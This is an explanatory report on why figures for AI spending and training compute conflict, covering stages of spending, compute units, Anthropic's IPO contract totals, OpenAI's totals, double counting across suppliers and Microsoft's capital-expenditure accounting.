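# Why reported AI spending and training-compute figures conflict, and what would make them reconcilable

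## How two correct figures for the same programme can differ

Governments, investors and journalists use the spending and computation figures that AI companies report to judge how large a programme is, what it will cost and how much of it goes to safety. Figures for a single programme can differ by a factor of ten or more. Mistakes and dishonesty explain some of this, but people also count different things under the same name. For example, one person may count planned spending while another counts money already spent, or one may count a whole research effort while another counts a single model.

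Several figures for AI spending by Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude chatbot, appeared in the autumn of 2026 as it prepared to sell shares to the public. In September Reuters reported that the company expected to spend at least $518 billion on AI infrastructure over a decade. On 26 October, the day Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US securities regulator, MarketWatch estimated up to $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) said the two figures were not interchangeable, because Reuters had used an earlier confidential prospectus and MarketWatch had added up deals on differing terms. Anthropic then disclosed its own total, which Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reported on 10 November as $900.9 billion. Tom's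 Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) put the company's computing bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.95 billion. Both numbers can be right, even though the bill is about a hundredth of the disclosed total.

### Training, inference and the units of computing

An AI model like those behind chatbots is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that a computer combines with an input to produce an output. Training means finding good values for those numbers. The developer runs huge quantities of text or other data through the model and adjusts the parameters slightly at each step to improve its predictions. The long first run on general data is called pre-training.

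The developer then adjusts the parameters further in post-training, using examples of good answers or rewards for solving problems. This has usually needed far less computing than pre-training. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, estimates that one post-training stage of Meta's Llama 3 405B model took about 1% as much computation as its pre-training. But it cites a post-training share of about 20% for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model built to reason through problems in steps.

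Inference is running a model to produce output, without changing its parameters. Chips in a data centre do this when a customer asks a chatbot a question. Developers also run inference for their own purposes, for example to generate training data for another model, so some inference is part of the cost of research.

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of these operations that someone attributes to making a model. Erben and colleagues put the pre-training of Llama 3 405B at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 38 followed by 24 zeros. FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, which measures a chip's speed in operations per second.

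A GPU-hour is one AI chip in use or reserved for one hour. (GPU stands for graphics processing unit, the commonest type of AI chip.) It measures chip time, much as a factory might count machine-hours, and the amount of arithmetic in an hour depends on how hard the chip works. Nvidia's H100 chip has a theoretical peak speed of roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the number format most common in training. An hour at that speed would yield

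10¹⁵ × 3,600 seconds = 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

No training run reaches the chip's peak speed, because parts of the chip spend time waiting for data or for earlier calculations to finish. Erben and colleagues put the usual utilisation, the fraction of the peak achieved, at 20% to 60% for language models. One GPU-hour therefore yields between 0.7 × 10¹⁸ and 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Two companies could each truthfully report a million GPU-hours on identical chips even if one had done three times as much arithmetic as the other.

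Spending is also an unsteady measure of computation, because prices change. The hourly rent for H100 chips on a one-year contract rose 60% in a year, according to figures from the consultancy SemiAnalysis in Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. A company that rented the same chips for the same hours at the new price would report 60% more spending for the same amount of computation.

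Different audiences receive figures in different units. The European Commission receives counts of floating-point operations (FLOP), because the EU's AI Act sets a threshold in those units. Investors receive dollar figures in a prospectus and in later accounts. The public mostly sees the figures reported in the news, which may be a contract total, a count of chips or a percentage. Each figure may suit its own audience, but it causes problems when someone uses it for another. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has argued that the lack of a standard for compute accounting makes it harder for companies to carry out due diligence, and for governments and researchers to study how computing relates to the progress and risks of AI.

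### Five questions that fix what a figure means

A reader can work out what most figures measure by asking which stage of spending they record, which work they include, whose accounts they come from, what period they cover, what unit they use, and what the spending was for.

The stage matters because a company may announce a plan, sign contracts for part of it, use the services and pay the bills at widely separated times, and each step has its own total. Even a single contract can have two totals. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed to an example in the prospectus of SpaceX, which rents computing capacity to Anthropic. Under agreements of May 2026, Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in the first two months, and either side could end the arrangement on 90 days' notice. The payments come to roughly $44 billion over the full term, but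 if Anthropic gave notice, it would still owe about $3.75 billion for the notice period.

Figures for a period that has already ended can differ just as widely. The Indian Express, in *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026), reported both a net loss of $80.7 billion and an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of 2026. Most of the gap came from a $72.4 billion accounting charge, which the company recorded because financial instruments that investors can convert into its shares had risen in value. The blogger TheZvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gave a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the same six months.

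It is often harder to find out which work a figure includes. Before training the model it will release, a developer runs many experiments and abandons a good number of them. Erben and colleagues recommend leaving those abandoned branches out of a model's training compute because they did not directly shape the final model's parameters. An accountant who wants to know what the research cost would include them. The two totals would cover different work, even though both sides agree on what ran in the data centre.

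Two correct figures can also differ because they come from different companies' accounts. Anthropic's monthly payment to SpaceX is a cost to Anthropic and income to SpaceX. An industry total that added SpaceX's spending on the data centre to Anthropic's rent for using it would count much of the same computing twice. The period a figure covers matters just as much. Much of Anthropic's $900.9 billion falls due over a period running to 2045, with only $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. For this reason, Observer called a direct comparison with the earlier ten-year estimate imprecise.

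Some reports count people rather than dollars or operations. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* gives an estimate by the business-intelligence firm Glass.ai that 373 people worked full time on safety at four leading AI companies, about 3% of their more than 11,000 employees. Safety's share of the money or the chips could be higher or lower.

Figures that agree on total spending can still differ in how they divide it by purpose. Of Anthropic's $8.95 billion computing bill for the half-year, Tom's Hardware attributed $2.38 billion to serving customers and estimated that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and the company's internal use of its own models. Free access to Claude accounted for the remainder. But Anthropic runs its computing as a single pool for all workloads and does not disclose how it decides the split, so outsiders cannot reproduce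 it. Safety work is even harder to separate out. Anthropic told Mint that an estimate of 119 safety staff was too low because safety work runs through all its key teams. A more careful search of staff profiles would not settle this, because the dispute is about what counts as safety work.

### An invented programme

Real companies disclose too little to show how all of these choices affect one set of numbers, so this example uses a hypothetical company that discloses everything. The company has announced a five-year AI programme, and the programme's first year has just ended.

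| What the amount covers | $ million |
|---|---|
| Spending announced for the five years | 1,000 |
| Computing under signed contracts | 600 |
| Computing used in year one, under those contracts | 150 |
| Payments made in year one | 120 |
| **How the 150 divides** | |
| Serving customers | 60 |
| Research, in total | 90 |
| **How the 90 divides** | |
| Final training run of the new model | 20 |
| Other research | 61 |
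| Safety research | 9 |

The company can truthfully call this a billion-dollar programme. Its treasurer can also truthfully say that it has cost $120 million so far, while its accountant will say $150 million, because the company has used $30 million worth of computing that it hasn't paid for yet. The figure given for the cost of the new model may be $20 million if it covers only the final run, or as high as $81 million if it also includes the other research that led up to the model.

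Safety received $9 million. That is 10% of the $90 million research total, 6% of the $150 million of computing used in the year, and 0.9% of the $1 billion announced. A company spokesman would presumably prefer the 10% and a critic the 0.9%, and both figures would be arithmetically correct.

The 0.9% is less informative than the other percentages because it compares one year of safety research with five years of planned spending. If the company spent $9 million on safety in each of the five years, the total would be $45 million, or 4.5% of the announced sum. The 10% and the 6% both compare periods of the same length, and the choice between them depends on whether the reader wants to know how the company divides its research or how it divides all its computing.

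The choice of total can also affect whether safety's share appears to change over time. Suppose that in year two the company serves twice as many customers, at a cost of $120 million, and leaves its research unchanged. Safety is still 10% of research, but its share of all computing drops from 6% to about 4.3%, even though no safety work has been cut. The opposite can happen when spending shifts towards research. Tom's Hardware calculated that serving customers took at most 44% of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% a year later. In a company with a shift like that, safety's share of all computing could grow while its share of research stayed constant.

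### Four kinds of discrepancy

The figures for the invented programme differ only because they are defined differently. None needs correcting, and a reader who knows what each figure covers can convert one to another. Figures can also disagree because of measurement error, a real change of plan or false reporting, and each of these needs a different response.

Measurement error occurs when people agree on what to count but count it imperfectly. For example, there are two common ways to estimate training compute. One multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the duration of the run and the utilisation. The other calculates the number of operations from the size of the model and the amount of training data. Across 23 pairs of estimates, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differed by about 1.4 times on average. Some of this difference may not be error, because the chip-based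 method counts all the computing on the hardware, while the other counts only the main calculations. An error of 1.4 times in the invented company's $20 million training run would put it at $14 million or $28 million. Either error is much smaller than the gap between $20 million and $81 million, which comes entirely from defining the cost differently. More accurate measurement would therefore be of little help to a reader who does not know which of those two costs a company has reported.

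Two correct figures can differ because a company's plans changed between reports. Anthropic's purchase commitments stood at $55 billion at the end of 2025 and about $314 billion nine months later, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss as $895 billion computing commitments raise IPO* (2026). Both figures cover the same company and category, so Anthropic probably signed many new contracts in between. Plans can also shrink. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, told Hindustan Times that firms had announced computing projects and then cancelled them or built far less than they had promised.

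A company's reported total can change because of what it counts, even if its plans stay the same. National Law Review, in *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026), noted that the company's total, then $895.4 billion, excluded another $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments because those arrangements had no fixed dollar amounts. If Anthropic and its suppliers later fix the amounts, the reported total could rise by more than $150 billion without the company planning to buy any more chips. The rise from Reuters' $518 billion to $900.9 billion probably combines new contracts, a longer time span and a different basis of counting, and readers cannot separate these effects using the totals alone.

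The remaining possibility is false reporting, where someone knowingly states a wrong figure or conceals the activity altogether. Erben and colleagues treat these as separate problems for a regulator. To check a declared amount, they suggest requiring estimates by both methods and looking for large gaps between them, or using the records of cloud companies that rent out the chips. Undeclared training runs are harder to find, so they propose monitoring large groups of chips and protecting employees who report such runs.

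Both kinds of check require a definition of which work to include. Any definition a regulator adopts may give developers a reason to design their training around it, complying with the wording while avoiding its intent. But a vague definition, or none, makes it even easier for a company to mislead. If the invented company reports $20 million as the cost of its model, and an investigator finds another $61 million of research behind it, the company can reply that it meant only the final run. Unless a rule had already settled which work to include, the investigator would have trouble showing that the report was false.

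## Pledged, committed, owed and paid: the stages of spending

The invented company's totals for spending announced, contracts signed, computing used and bills paid each measure a different stage of spending. The stages are harder to separate in real contracts, because a company can sign a contract for one amount but be legally bound to pay much less.

A pledge is a publicly stated intention to spend. No binding contract or budget backs it, so a company can scale it back. Stargate began as a pledge in January 2025, when OpenAI and its partners said they intended to invest $500 billion in AI data centres over four years.

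A commitment is an amount the spender has promised in a signed agreement, possibly with conditions or a right to cancel. An obligation is the amount the spender is legally bound to pay. One way to find the obligation is to ask what the company would still owe if it stopped buying computing tomorrow. Under the SpaceX agreements of May 2026, Anthropic had a commitment of about $44 billion but an obligation of only about $3.75 billion, which covered the notice period.

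An accrued expense is the cost of what the spender has used in a period, whether or not it has paid. A disbursement is a payment. Either can come first. A company that prepays for a year of cloud computing in January makes one disbursement and records the expense month by month. A company that pays its bills after 60 days records the expense before the disbursement.

The totals for these stages overlap, so adding them together would count some money more than once. Not every dollar passes through every stage. A contract that the customer cancels never becomes an expense, and a company that rents chips at short notice can incur a large expense that was never announced.

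### The words governments use

Governments define the stages of spending more strictly than AI companies do, but they use some of the same words for different stages than the companies do. In the US federal budget, Congress grants budget authority, which is legal permission to take on obligations. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, defines an obligation in *A Glossary of Terms Used in the Federal Budget Process* (2005) as "a definite commitment that creates a legal liability of the government". The payment that follows is an outlay. An agency may obligate money in one year and pay it out over the next five, so its obligations and outlays for a single year can differ widely.

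The same glossary gives "commitment" a much weaker meaning: an agency's internal reservation of funds for an obligation it has not yet made. The OECD's Development Assistance Committee, a group of aid-giving governments, uses the word for something firmer. Its commitment is a written obligation with the necessary funds behind it. A donor government records the full amount at the start, however long the payments will take. The nearest equivalents are:

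| Stage | US federal accounts | OECD aid statistics | Company reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | Budget request | Announcement | Announced plan |
| Commitment | Potential value of a contract | No separate stage | Contract total, including cancellable parts |
| Obligation | Obligation | Commitment | Non-cancellable purchase obligation or lease |
| Accrued expense | Cost in an agency's financial statements | No separate stage | Expense |
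| Disbursement | Outlay | Disbursement | Cash payment |

Estimates of growth in federal AI spending can differ widely depending on whether they count the potential value of contracts or the funds agencies have obligated. *The Evolution of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Spending by the U.S. Government* (Larson, Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2024), a study for the Brookings Institution, compares the contracts in place up to August 2022 with those a year later. Their potential value, which is what the government would spend if it used every option in them, rose from $355 million to $4.56 billion, while obligated funds rose from $261 million to $675 million. Potential value grew almost thirteenfold and obligations 2.6 times, so obligations fell from 74% of potential value to 15%.

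US support for the chipmaker Intel went through several stages under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories. In March 2024 the Commerce Department proposed up to $8.5 billion in a non-binding preliminary agreement. In November 2024 it signed an award of up to $7.86 billion, payable as Intel reached project milestones. By August 2025 Intel had received $2.2 billion, less than a third of the award, as a plain grant. That month the government agreed to provide the remaining $5.7 billion in return for shares.

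### What a computing contract obliges a company to pay

Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon's cloud business by April 2036. Mint's *Explained* reports that if Anthropic spends less, it must pay the difference, which the contract calls a true-up payment. For example, if it had bought only $80 billion of computing by the end of the term, it would owe Amazon another $30 billion. Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach. This arrangement is known as take-or-pay, because the customer must pay the minimum even if it doesn't take the service.

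Google and Microsoft have similar terms. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, added the minimums of $121.3 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft to get $276.2 billion. He also pointed out that Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver capacity. It must pay for delivered chips even if it doesn't use them, but not for chips that never arrive.

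Chips are less certain to arrive when the supplier is young. Nscale, a data-centre company, agreed in August 2026 to provide Anthropic with $44.6 billion of computing at a future campus in West Virginia. According to ServerNews' *Nscale ввела в эксплуатацию два ЦОД и 25 тыс. ИИ-ускорителей*, Nscale had not yet signed any agreement to finance the work, and Anthropic may be able to leave without liability if the chips are late. Nscale put its take-or-pay contracts at $105.8 billion in total, of which only $6.4 billion was already active. On 29 September Anthropic exercised a right to seek capacity in a second building on the campus, which gave the companies 60 days to negotiate in good faith. Until they sign a contract, that capacity is closer to pledged than committed.

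Some of Anthropic's largest contracts are leases, which give the customer control of particular equipment or buildings for a fixed time. Anthropic has five-year leases with Broadcom, a chip company, for about $161.2 billion of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. Neither side can cancel these leases unless the other defaults. Under US accounting rules, a lease goes onto the customer's balance sheet only when the equipment becomes available to use. Before that, the customer mentions it in the notes to its accounts.

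A reader who looks only at capital expenditure can miss most of a programme. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, found that Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not begun by 30 June 2026. That is more than 600 times the $482 million it spent on property and equipment in the first half of the year.

Companies also report purchase obligations, which the US securities regulator, the SEC, defined as enforceable agreements that fix all the significant terms, including minimum quantities, how the price is set and the approximate timing. The SEC used to require a table of these obligations. It dropped that requirement in 2020, though companies can still publish one.

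### Anthropic's contract totals

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the SEC. IBTimes UK noted that the public version of 26 October (SEC registration number 333-299633) redacted the total of Anthropic's commitments, and Tom's Hardware found the table of contractual obligations blank. Journalists who wanted a total in late October therefore had to add up individual contracts, and they chose different ones. Anthropic disclosed a total of $895.4 billion on 2 November and raised it to $900.9 billion on 10 November. It filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) a week later.

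The earliest total, $518 billion, came from the confidential draft. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a republished Reuters report of 29 September, listed the planned spending by partner: $161.2 billion for Broadcom, $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $84.5 billion for Elon Musk's xAI (now the AI business of SpaceX), $31.4 billion for Microsoft and $20 billion for the chipmaker AMD. Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft account for $413.7 billion, the roughly 80% that Anthropic described as non-cancellable or payable regardless of usage. The xAI amount was a maximum, and Anthropic could cancel most of it on 90 days' notice. The AMD amount was what Anthropic expected to spend, with no fixed sum set.

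So even the $518 billion figure mixed obligations with weaker promises. CNA called it comparable in scale to Stargate, but it covered one company's contracts, while Stargate was a plan whose cost several companies expected to share.

The contract amounts in Tom's Hardware make it possible to get from the $518 billion to the later totals:

| Step | Change ($ billion) | Running total ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
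| Six partners in the draft prospectus | | 518.2 |
| Larger amounts for SpaceX (+36.0), Microsoft (+13.5) and Google (+3.4) | +52.9 | 571.1 |
| Add Nscale (44.6) and Lambda (41.3) | +85.9 | 657.0 |
| Add TPUs for 2028–2031, at the top of the estimated range | +150.0 | 807.0 |
| Remove those TPUs and the AMD chips, which have no fixed price | −170.0 | 637.0 |
| Google's minimum rises to 121.3 | +6.8 | 643.8 |
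| Remainder, found by subtraction | +251.6 | 895.4 |

The $807.0 billion figure is the top of the range that Tom's Hardware calculated, and it matches MarketWatch's estimate of "up to $807 billion". More than half of the increase from $518.2 billion comes from the TPUs for 2028 to 2031. Anthropic's payments for those TPUs are the least certain part of the total because they depend on how much capacity the suppliers make available. Without them, the total would be $657 billion.

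Some of the increase reflects real growth in Anthropic's plans. Its dealings with SpaceX rose from about $44 billion in May to a maximum of $84.5 billion in the draft and $120.5 billion in October, and it signed further agreements with SpaceX over those months. But Anthropic made the Nscale deal in August, before Reuters published its $518 billion total, so the deal's absence from that total probably reflects the age of the draft or Reuters's choice of partners.

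Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) adds seven named contracts to get roughly $637 billion, the same as the table's running total excluding amounts without a fixed price. Reuters's later figure of "more than $600 billion" is consistent with this kind of count.

Other tallies were narrower or had unclear boundaries. The Wall Street Journal's figure of around $450 billion, which Zvi quotes, covered cloud computing agreements, so it apparently left out the Broadcom leases. Fortune's figure was $542 billion to $567 billion. According to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*, that range combined $417 billion of agreements with the TPUs for 2028 to 2031, and the $417 billion dated from the end of 2025.

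That date is hard to believe. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, excluding leases, were about $55 billion at the end of 2025. For the total to have been $417 billion then, leases would have had to make up the other $362 billion, which is more than all the leases that had yet to begin six months later. The $417 billion figure more likely dates from 2026.

### What the company's own total includes

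The $895.4 billion and $807 billion totals cover different sets of agreements. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) explains that the $895.4 billion excludes agreements without a fixed value. It leaves out the later TPUs and, most likely, the AMD chips, but is still larger because it includes contracts that the press had not counted.

Those contracts should make up most of the remaining $251.6 billion. One of them may be a five-year lease for Anthropic Direct, a programme in which the company leases capacity in data centres that partners build and run. UA.News put the lease payments at $125.2 billion, excluding interest. But Broadcom's leases also run for five years, so the table may already include some of that amount.

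On 30 June Anthropic had $265.6 billion of minimum purchase commitments and $321.4 billion of leases that had not begun, or $587 billion in all. Tom's Hardware counted about $245 billion of new minimums after that date, including leases, which would bring the total to about $832 billion, roughly 7% below $895.4 billion. Most of the growth since June therefore seems to come from new contracts, and at most a small part from a change in what Anthropic counts.

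Of the $895.4 billion total, about $213.8 billion depends on conditions that the parties have yet to meet, or comes from agreements that they have a right to terminate. The conditions include suppliers obtaining finance, buildings and regulatory approval. The remaining $681.6 billion, or 76%, is firm. In *Future in motion*, Muppidi and Huang described the whole total as deals that Anthropic "largely cannot back out of". That is a fair description of the firm commitments, but it is misleading to include the other $213.8 billion.

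Three contracts add up to nearly the $213.8 billion that is uncertain, but the SpaceX contract doesn't fit the reported timing of payments. SpaceX accounts for up to $120.5 billion, Nscale for $44.6 billion, and $34.9 billion of the Lambda deal lapses if Lambda fails to secure a building in time and either side chooses to leave. These come to $200 billion. Radar Digital reported that only $4.3 billion of the uncertain part was due in the year to September 2027. Anthropic can leave the SpaceX contract on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027, so it could be out by July. At the full rate of $3.1 billion a month, it would then avoid $9.3 billion in payments for July to September alone, more than the $4.3 billion reported.

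Anthropic must therefore have treated at least part of the SpaceX contract differently. It may have left the cancellable payments out of its total, in which case the unexplained remainder in the table is even larger. Or it may have counted them as firm because, on 30 September, it could not yet use its right to cancel. If so, the $681.6 billion overstates what Anthropic would have to pay. Even at the full monthly rate from October 2026 to June 2027, it would owe SpaceX about $28 billion before it could cancel. It could avoid about $93 billion of the maximum, which would reduce the firm part of the total to about $589 billion.

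### From contracts to bills

Anthropic's contract total of $900.9 billion is about a hundred times its $8.95 billion computing expense for the first half of 2026, mostly because the two figures cover different lengths of time. The contracts run for just over nineteen years from September 2026, about 38 times as long as the six months the expense covers. Spread evenly, the contract total would be $47 billion a year, or 2.6 times the first half's annualized expense of $18 billion.

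The payments are much larger in the early years, though. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reported that $451.6 billion falls before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. That works out at about $106 billion a year through 2030 and $30 billion a year afterwards. A company in 2026 has not yet signed most of the contracts it will need in the 2030s, so the lower later figure doesn't mean that Anthropic plans to shrink.

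Expenses have started to rise towards the contracted level. Observer reported about $18.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026, which implies roughly $9.9 billion in the third quarter, more than in the whole first half. At that rate, a year's expenses would be about $39 billion, well below the $70.7 billion due in the twelve months to September 2027.

Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reported that Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term computing at much higher prices when demand exceeded its contracted capacity. An outsider could not have predicted the company's computing bill even from a full list of its multi-year contracts.

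Anthropic has said that it pays for computing and records the expense as the capacity becomes available, so for most of its contracts the two stages should be close together. Subtracting the cash it holds from the cash it has raised still understates its spending, because money from customers covers part of that spending. Zvi points out that the company had raised $141.1 billion by 30 June and still held $131.7 billion, and took this to mean that it had spent very little. It had paid out much more than the $9.4 billion difference, since its computing expense for 2025 and the first half of 2026 alone was over $16 billion.

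Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company has to sign contracts for computing capacity years before it knows how much revenue the capacity will bring in. Too little capacity would send customers to competitors, and too much could leave the company unable to pay. According to EconoTimes, he said that Anthropic plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, meaning that it expects growth to be faster than this in about nine cases out of ten. If he is right, the contract total is a cautious estimate of how much computing Anthropic thinks it will want, but investors cannot check the forecast behind it.

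### OpenAI's totals

OpenAI's totals have gone down as well as up. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote in November 2025 that the company was looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect around $600 billion in computing spending by 2030. This looks like a cut of more than half, and CNBC presented it as a reset of expectations.

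The shorter period could explain much of the drop. Spread evenly over eight years, $1.4 trillion is $175 billion a year, or $875 billion for the five years to 2030. On that assumption, the earlier end date accounts for $525 billion of the $800 billion difference, and a smaller plan would have to account for the other $275 billion. But AI companies' spending has been growing quickly, so an even spread is unlikely. If OpenAI had expected to spend only about 43% of the money in the first five years, the $600 billion would match the original plan. Unless OpenAI publishes a yearly schedule, readers can't tell from the two totals whether it reduced its plans.

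The $1.4 trillion and $600 billion figures may also describe different stages of spending. When Altman gave the first figure, three of OpenAI's largest cloud deals had known values, totaling $588 billion: $300 billion with Oracle, according to press reports, $250 billion with Microsoft and $38 billion with Amazon. Much of the rest presumably came from chip deals with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which the companies had announced in gigawatts of electrical capacity without a dollar total. Altman called the whole $1.4 trillion "commitments", but some of it was probably closer to a pledge, since the Nvidia deal was still a letter of intent. The $600 billion was a spending target, which a company can set without signing contracts for all of it.

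Two later totals for OpenAI, $750 billion and $856 billion, could reflect higher planned spending per year, a later end date or both. The $600 billion works out at $120 billion a year over five years. At that rate, a sixth year would bring the total to $720 billion and a seventh to $840 billion, so later end dates could account for most of each increase.

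## Which organisation records a cost, and in which year

An AI developer records an expense when it starts using the computing it has ordered. The chipmaker and the company that owns the chips record the same hardware in their accounts under different names, and often in different years.

### One chip in three sets of accounts

Suppose a cloud company buys an AI chip for $40,000, keeps it for five years and rents it to an AI developer for $14,000 a year. The chipmaker records revenue of $40,000 when it delivers the chip. The cloud company records capital expenditure of $40,000, because the chip will last for several years. It deducts the price from its profit over the five years it expects to use the chip, and this yearly charge of $8,000 is called depreciation. The developer doesn't own the chip, so it records its rent as an expense in the year it uses the chip. The rent is higher than the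 depreciation because it also has to cover electricity, the building, staff and the cloud company's profit.

| Entry in the accounts | Year one ($) | Five years ($) |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker's revenue | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Cloud company's capital expenditure | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Cloud company's depreciation | 8,000 | 40,000 |
| Developer's rent | 14,000 | 70,000 |

The developer pays $70,000 over the five years to use the one chip. Adding the revenue, the capital expenditure and the rent gives $94,000 for the first year and $150,000 for the five years. The five-year sum counts the chip's $40,000 price three times, as the chipmaker's revenue, as the cloud company's purchase and as part of the rent. Adding depreciation would count it a fourth time.

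An industry total can avoid this by using one kind of entry throughout. Capital expenditure measures the hardware that companies acquire, and rent measures what developers pay to use it. The total can also count only what each company adds to the price. The chipmaker adds $40,000 and the cloud company adds $30,000, which again gives $70,000. Accountants cancel out sales between companies in the same corporate group for a similar reason, but nobody does this for separate companies that trade with each other.

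The overlap is large. OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which the journalist Ed Zitron made public, showed total costs of $34 billion. Close to half of that went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest computing supplier, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors. So roughly $17 billion was a cost to OpenAI and revenue to Microsoft, and some of it paid for servers that Microsoft had already recorded as capital expenditure. Adding OpenAI's costs to Microsoft's capital expenditure would count those servers twice, possibly in different years.

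Other companies can stand between the chipmaker and the developer. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* described deals in which a company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, while the chip company Broadcom backs the debt. The first deal raised $35 billion, and Broadcom announced a $63 billion deal on the day Anthropic published its prospectus. The loans, the chip sales and Anthropic's rent all relate to the same hardware. A tally of the big cloud companies' capital expenditure would omit these chips, because none of those companies bought them.

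Comparisons between developers can mislead because developers account for chips differently. Google trains its models largely on chips it owns, and records their cost as capital expenditure and then depreciation. Anthropic rents most of its chips. Comparing the two by capital expenditure alone would greatly understate the size of Anthropic's programme, and comparing them by rent alone would greatly understate Google's.

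### Capital expenditure and cash paid

A company's headline capital expenditure often includes leases that it will pay off over many years, so the figure can exceed the cash it has paid out. For April to June 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported capital expenditure of $41 billion and cash payments of $35.8 billion for property and equipment.

Most of the gap came from finance leases, which accountants treat much like purchases because they give the customer so much of an asset's life or value. When a finance lease begins, Microsoft adds the value of all the future payments to its capital expenditure at once. It began $5.6 billion of these leases in the quarter, mainly for large data-centre sites.

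| Step | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Capital expenditure, as announced | 41.0 |
| Remove finance leases | −5.6 |
| Difference in timing between deliveries and payments, found by subtraction | +0.4 |
| Cash paid for property and equipment | 35.8 |

The choice of figure affects other calculations, such as free cash flow, which is the cash a business generates after paying for its property and equipment. Microsoft's operations brought in $55.4 billion, and subtracting the $35.8 billion it paid for property and equipment leaves the $19.6 billion of free cash flow that it reported. Subtracting the headline $41 billion instead would give $14.4 billion, about a quarter too low.

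The two figures can also grow at very different rates, so two accurate reports can give different growth for the same quarter. In the next quarter, July to September, Microsoft's capital expenditure rose 30% from a year earlier, from $34.9 billion to $45.2 billion, according to CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*. But its cash spending on property and equipment nearly doubled to $39 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft beats expectations fuelled by Azure cloud business* (2026). Microsoft attributed the difference to a smaller share of finance leases and to the timing gap between receiving goods and paying for them, as reported in 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026).

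### A $15 billion fall with no change of plan

Microsoft's capital expenditure excludes operating leases, which accountants treat as ordinary rental. US accounting rules use several tests to distinguish these from finance leases. One is whether the lease covers the major part of the asset's remaining life, which many companies take to mean at least 75%.

In July 2026 Microsoft raised the assumed life of its data centres and offices from 15 years to 25. A 15-year lease on a new building used to cover 100% of the building's assumed life, which made it a finance lease. The same lease now covers 60%, so Microsoft will usually classify it as an operating lease and exclude it from capital expenditure.

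Microsoft's forecast for 2026 fell from about $190 billion to about $175 billion. Benzinga's *Microsoft’s $15 Billion Capex Cut Isn’t a Cut at All* (2026) explains that the whole difference came from the accounting change. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* described the forecast as "unchanged at about $175 billion". The investment plan was unchanged but the number was new, so a reader who remembered $190 billion from April would have had trouble reconciling the two figures.

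By late October the forecast was down to about $170 billion, according to The Straits Times. The likely cause this time was delay, as Microsoft's head of investor relations told CNA that some capacity from other companies had arrived later than expected and that the underlying plans were the same. Of the $20 billion drop over six months, $15 billion was therefore reclassification and the other $5 billion was probably delay.

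The new useful lives for buildings took effect on 1 July, so Microsoft's total for 2026 counts leases differently in each half of the year. The change also distorts the 30% growth in the September quarter. If half of the $15 billion reclassification fell in that quarter, capital expenditure on the old basis would have been about $52.7 billion, a rise of 51%.

Microsoft still has to pay the rent on these buildings. Most of each finance lease payment counts as repaying debt, which free cash flow excludes, whereas operating lease payments are running costs, which reduce free cash flow. The change therefore lowers Microsoft's reported capital expenditure now and will somewhat lower its reported free cash flow in later years, although the contracts may be identical.

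### How long the servers are assumed to last

The assumed life of equipment also determines how much of its cost a company records each year. A company that buys $60 million of servers and expects to use them for three years records depreciation of $20 million a year. If it expects to use them for six, it records $10 million a year. Total depreciation is $60 million either way, but the six-year assumption makes profit $10 million higher in each of the first three years and $10 million lower in each of the next three.

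A company can change its estimate of how long its servers will last. Suppose it buys servers for $60 million, expects them to last three years and records $20 million in the first year. If it then decides they will last six years in all, it spreads the remaining $40 million over five years, and the yearly charge drops to $8 million. Somebody looking only at expenses might think the company had cut its AI programme by more than half.

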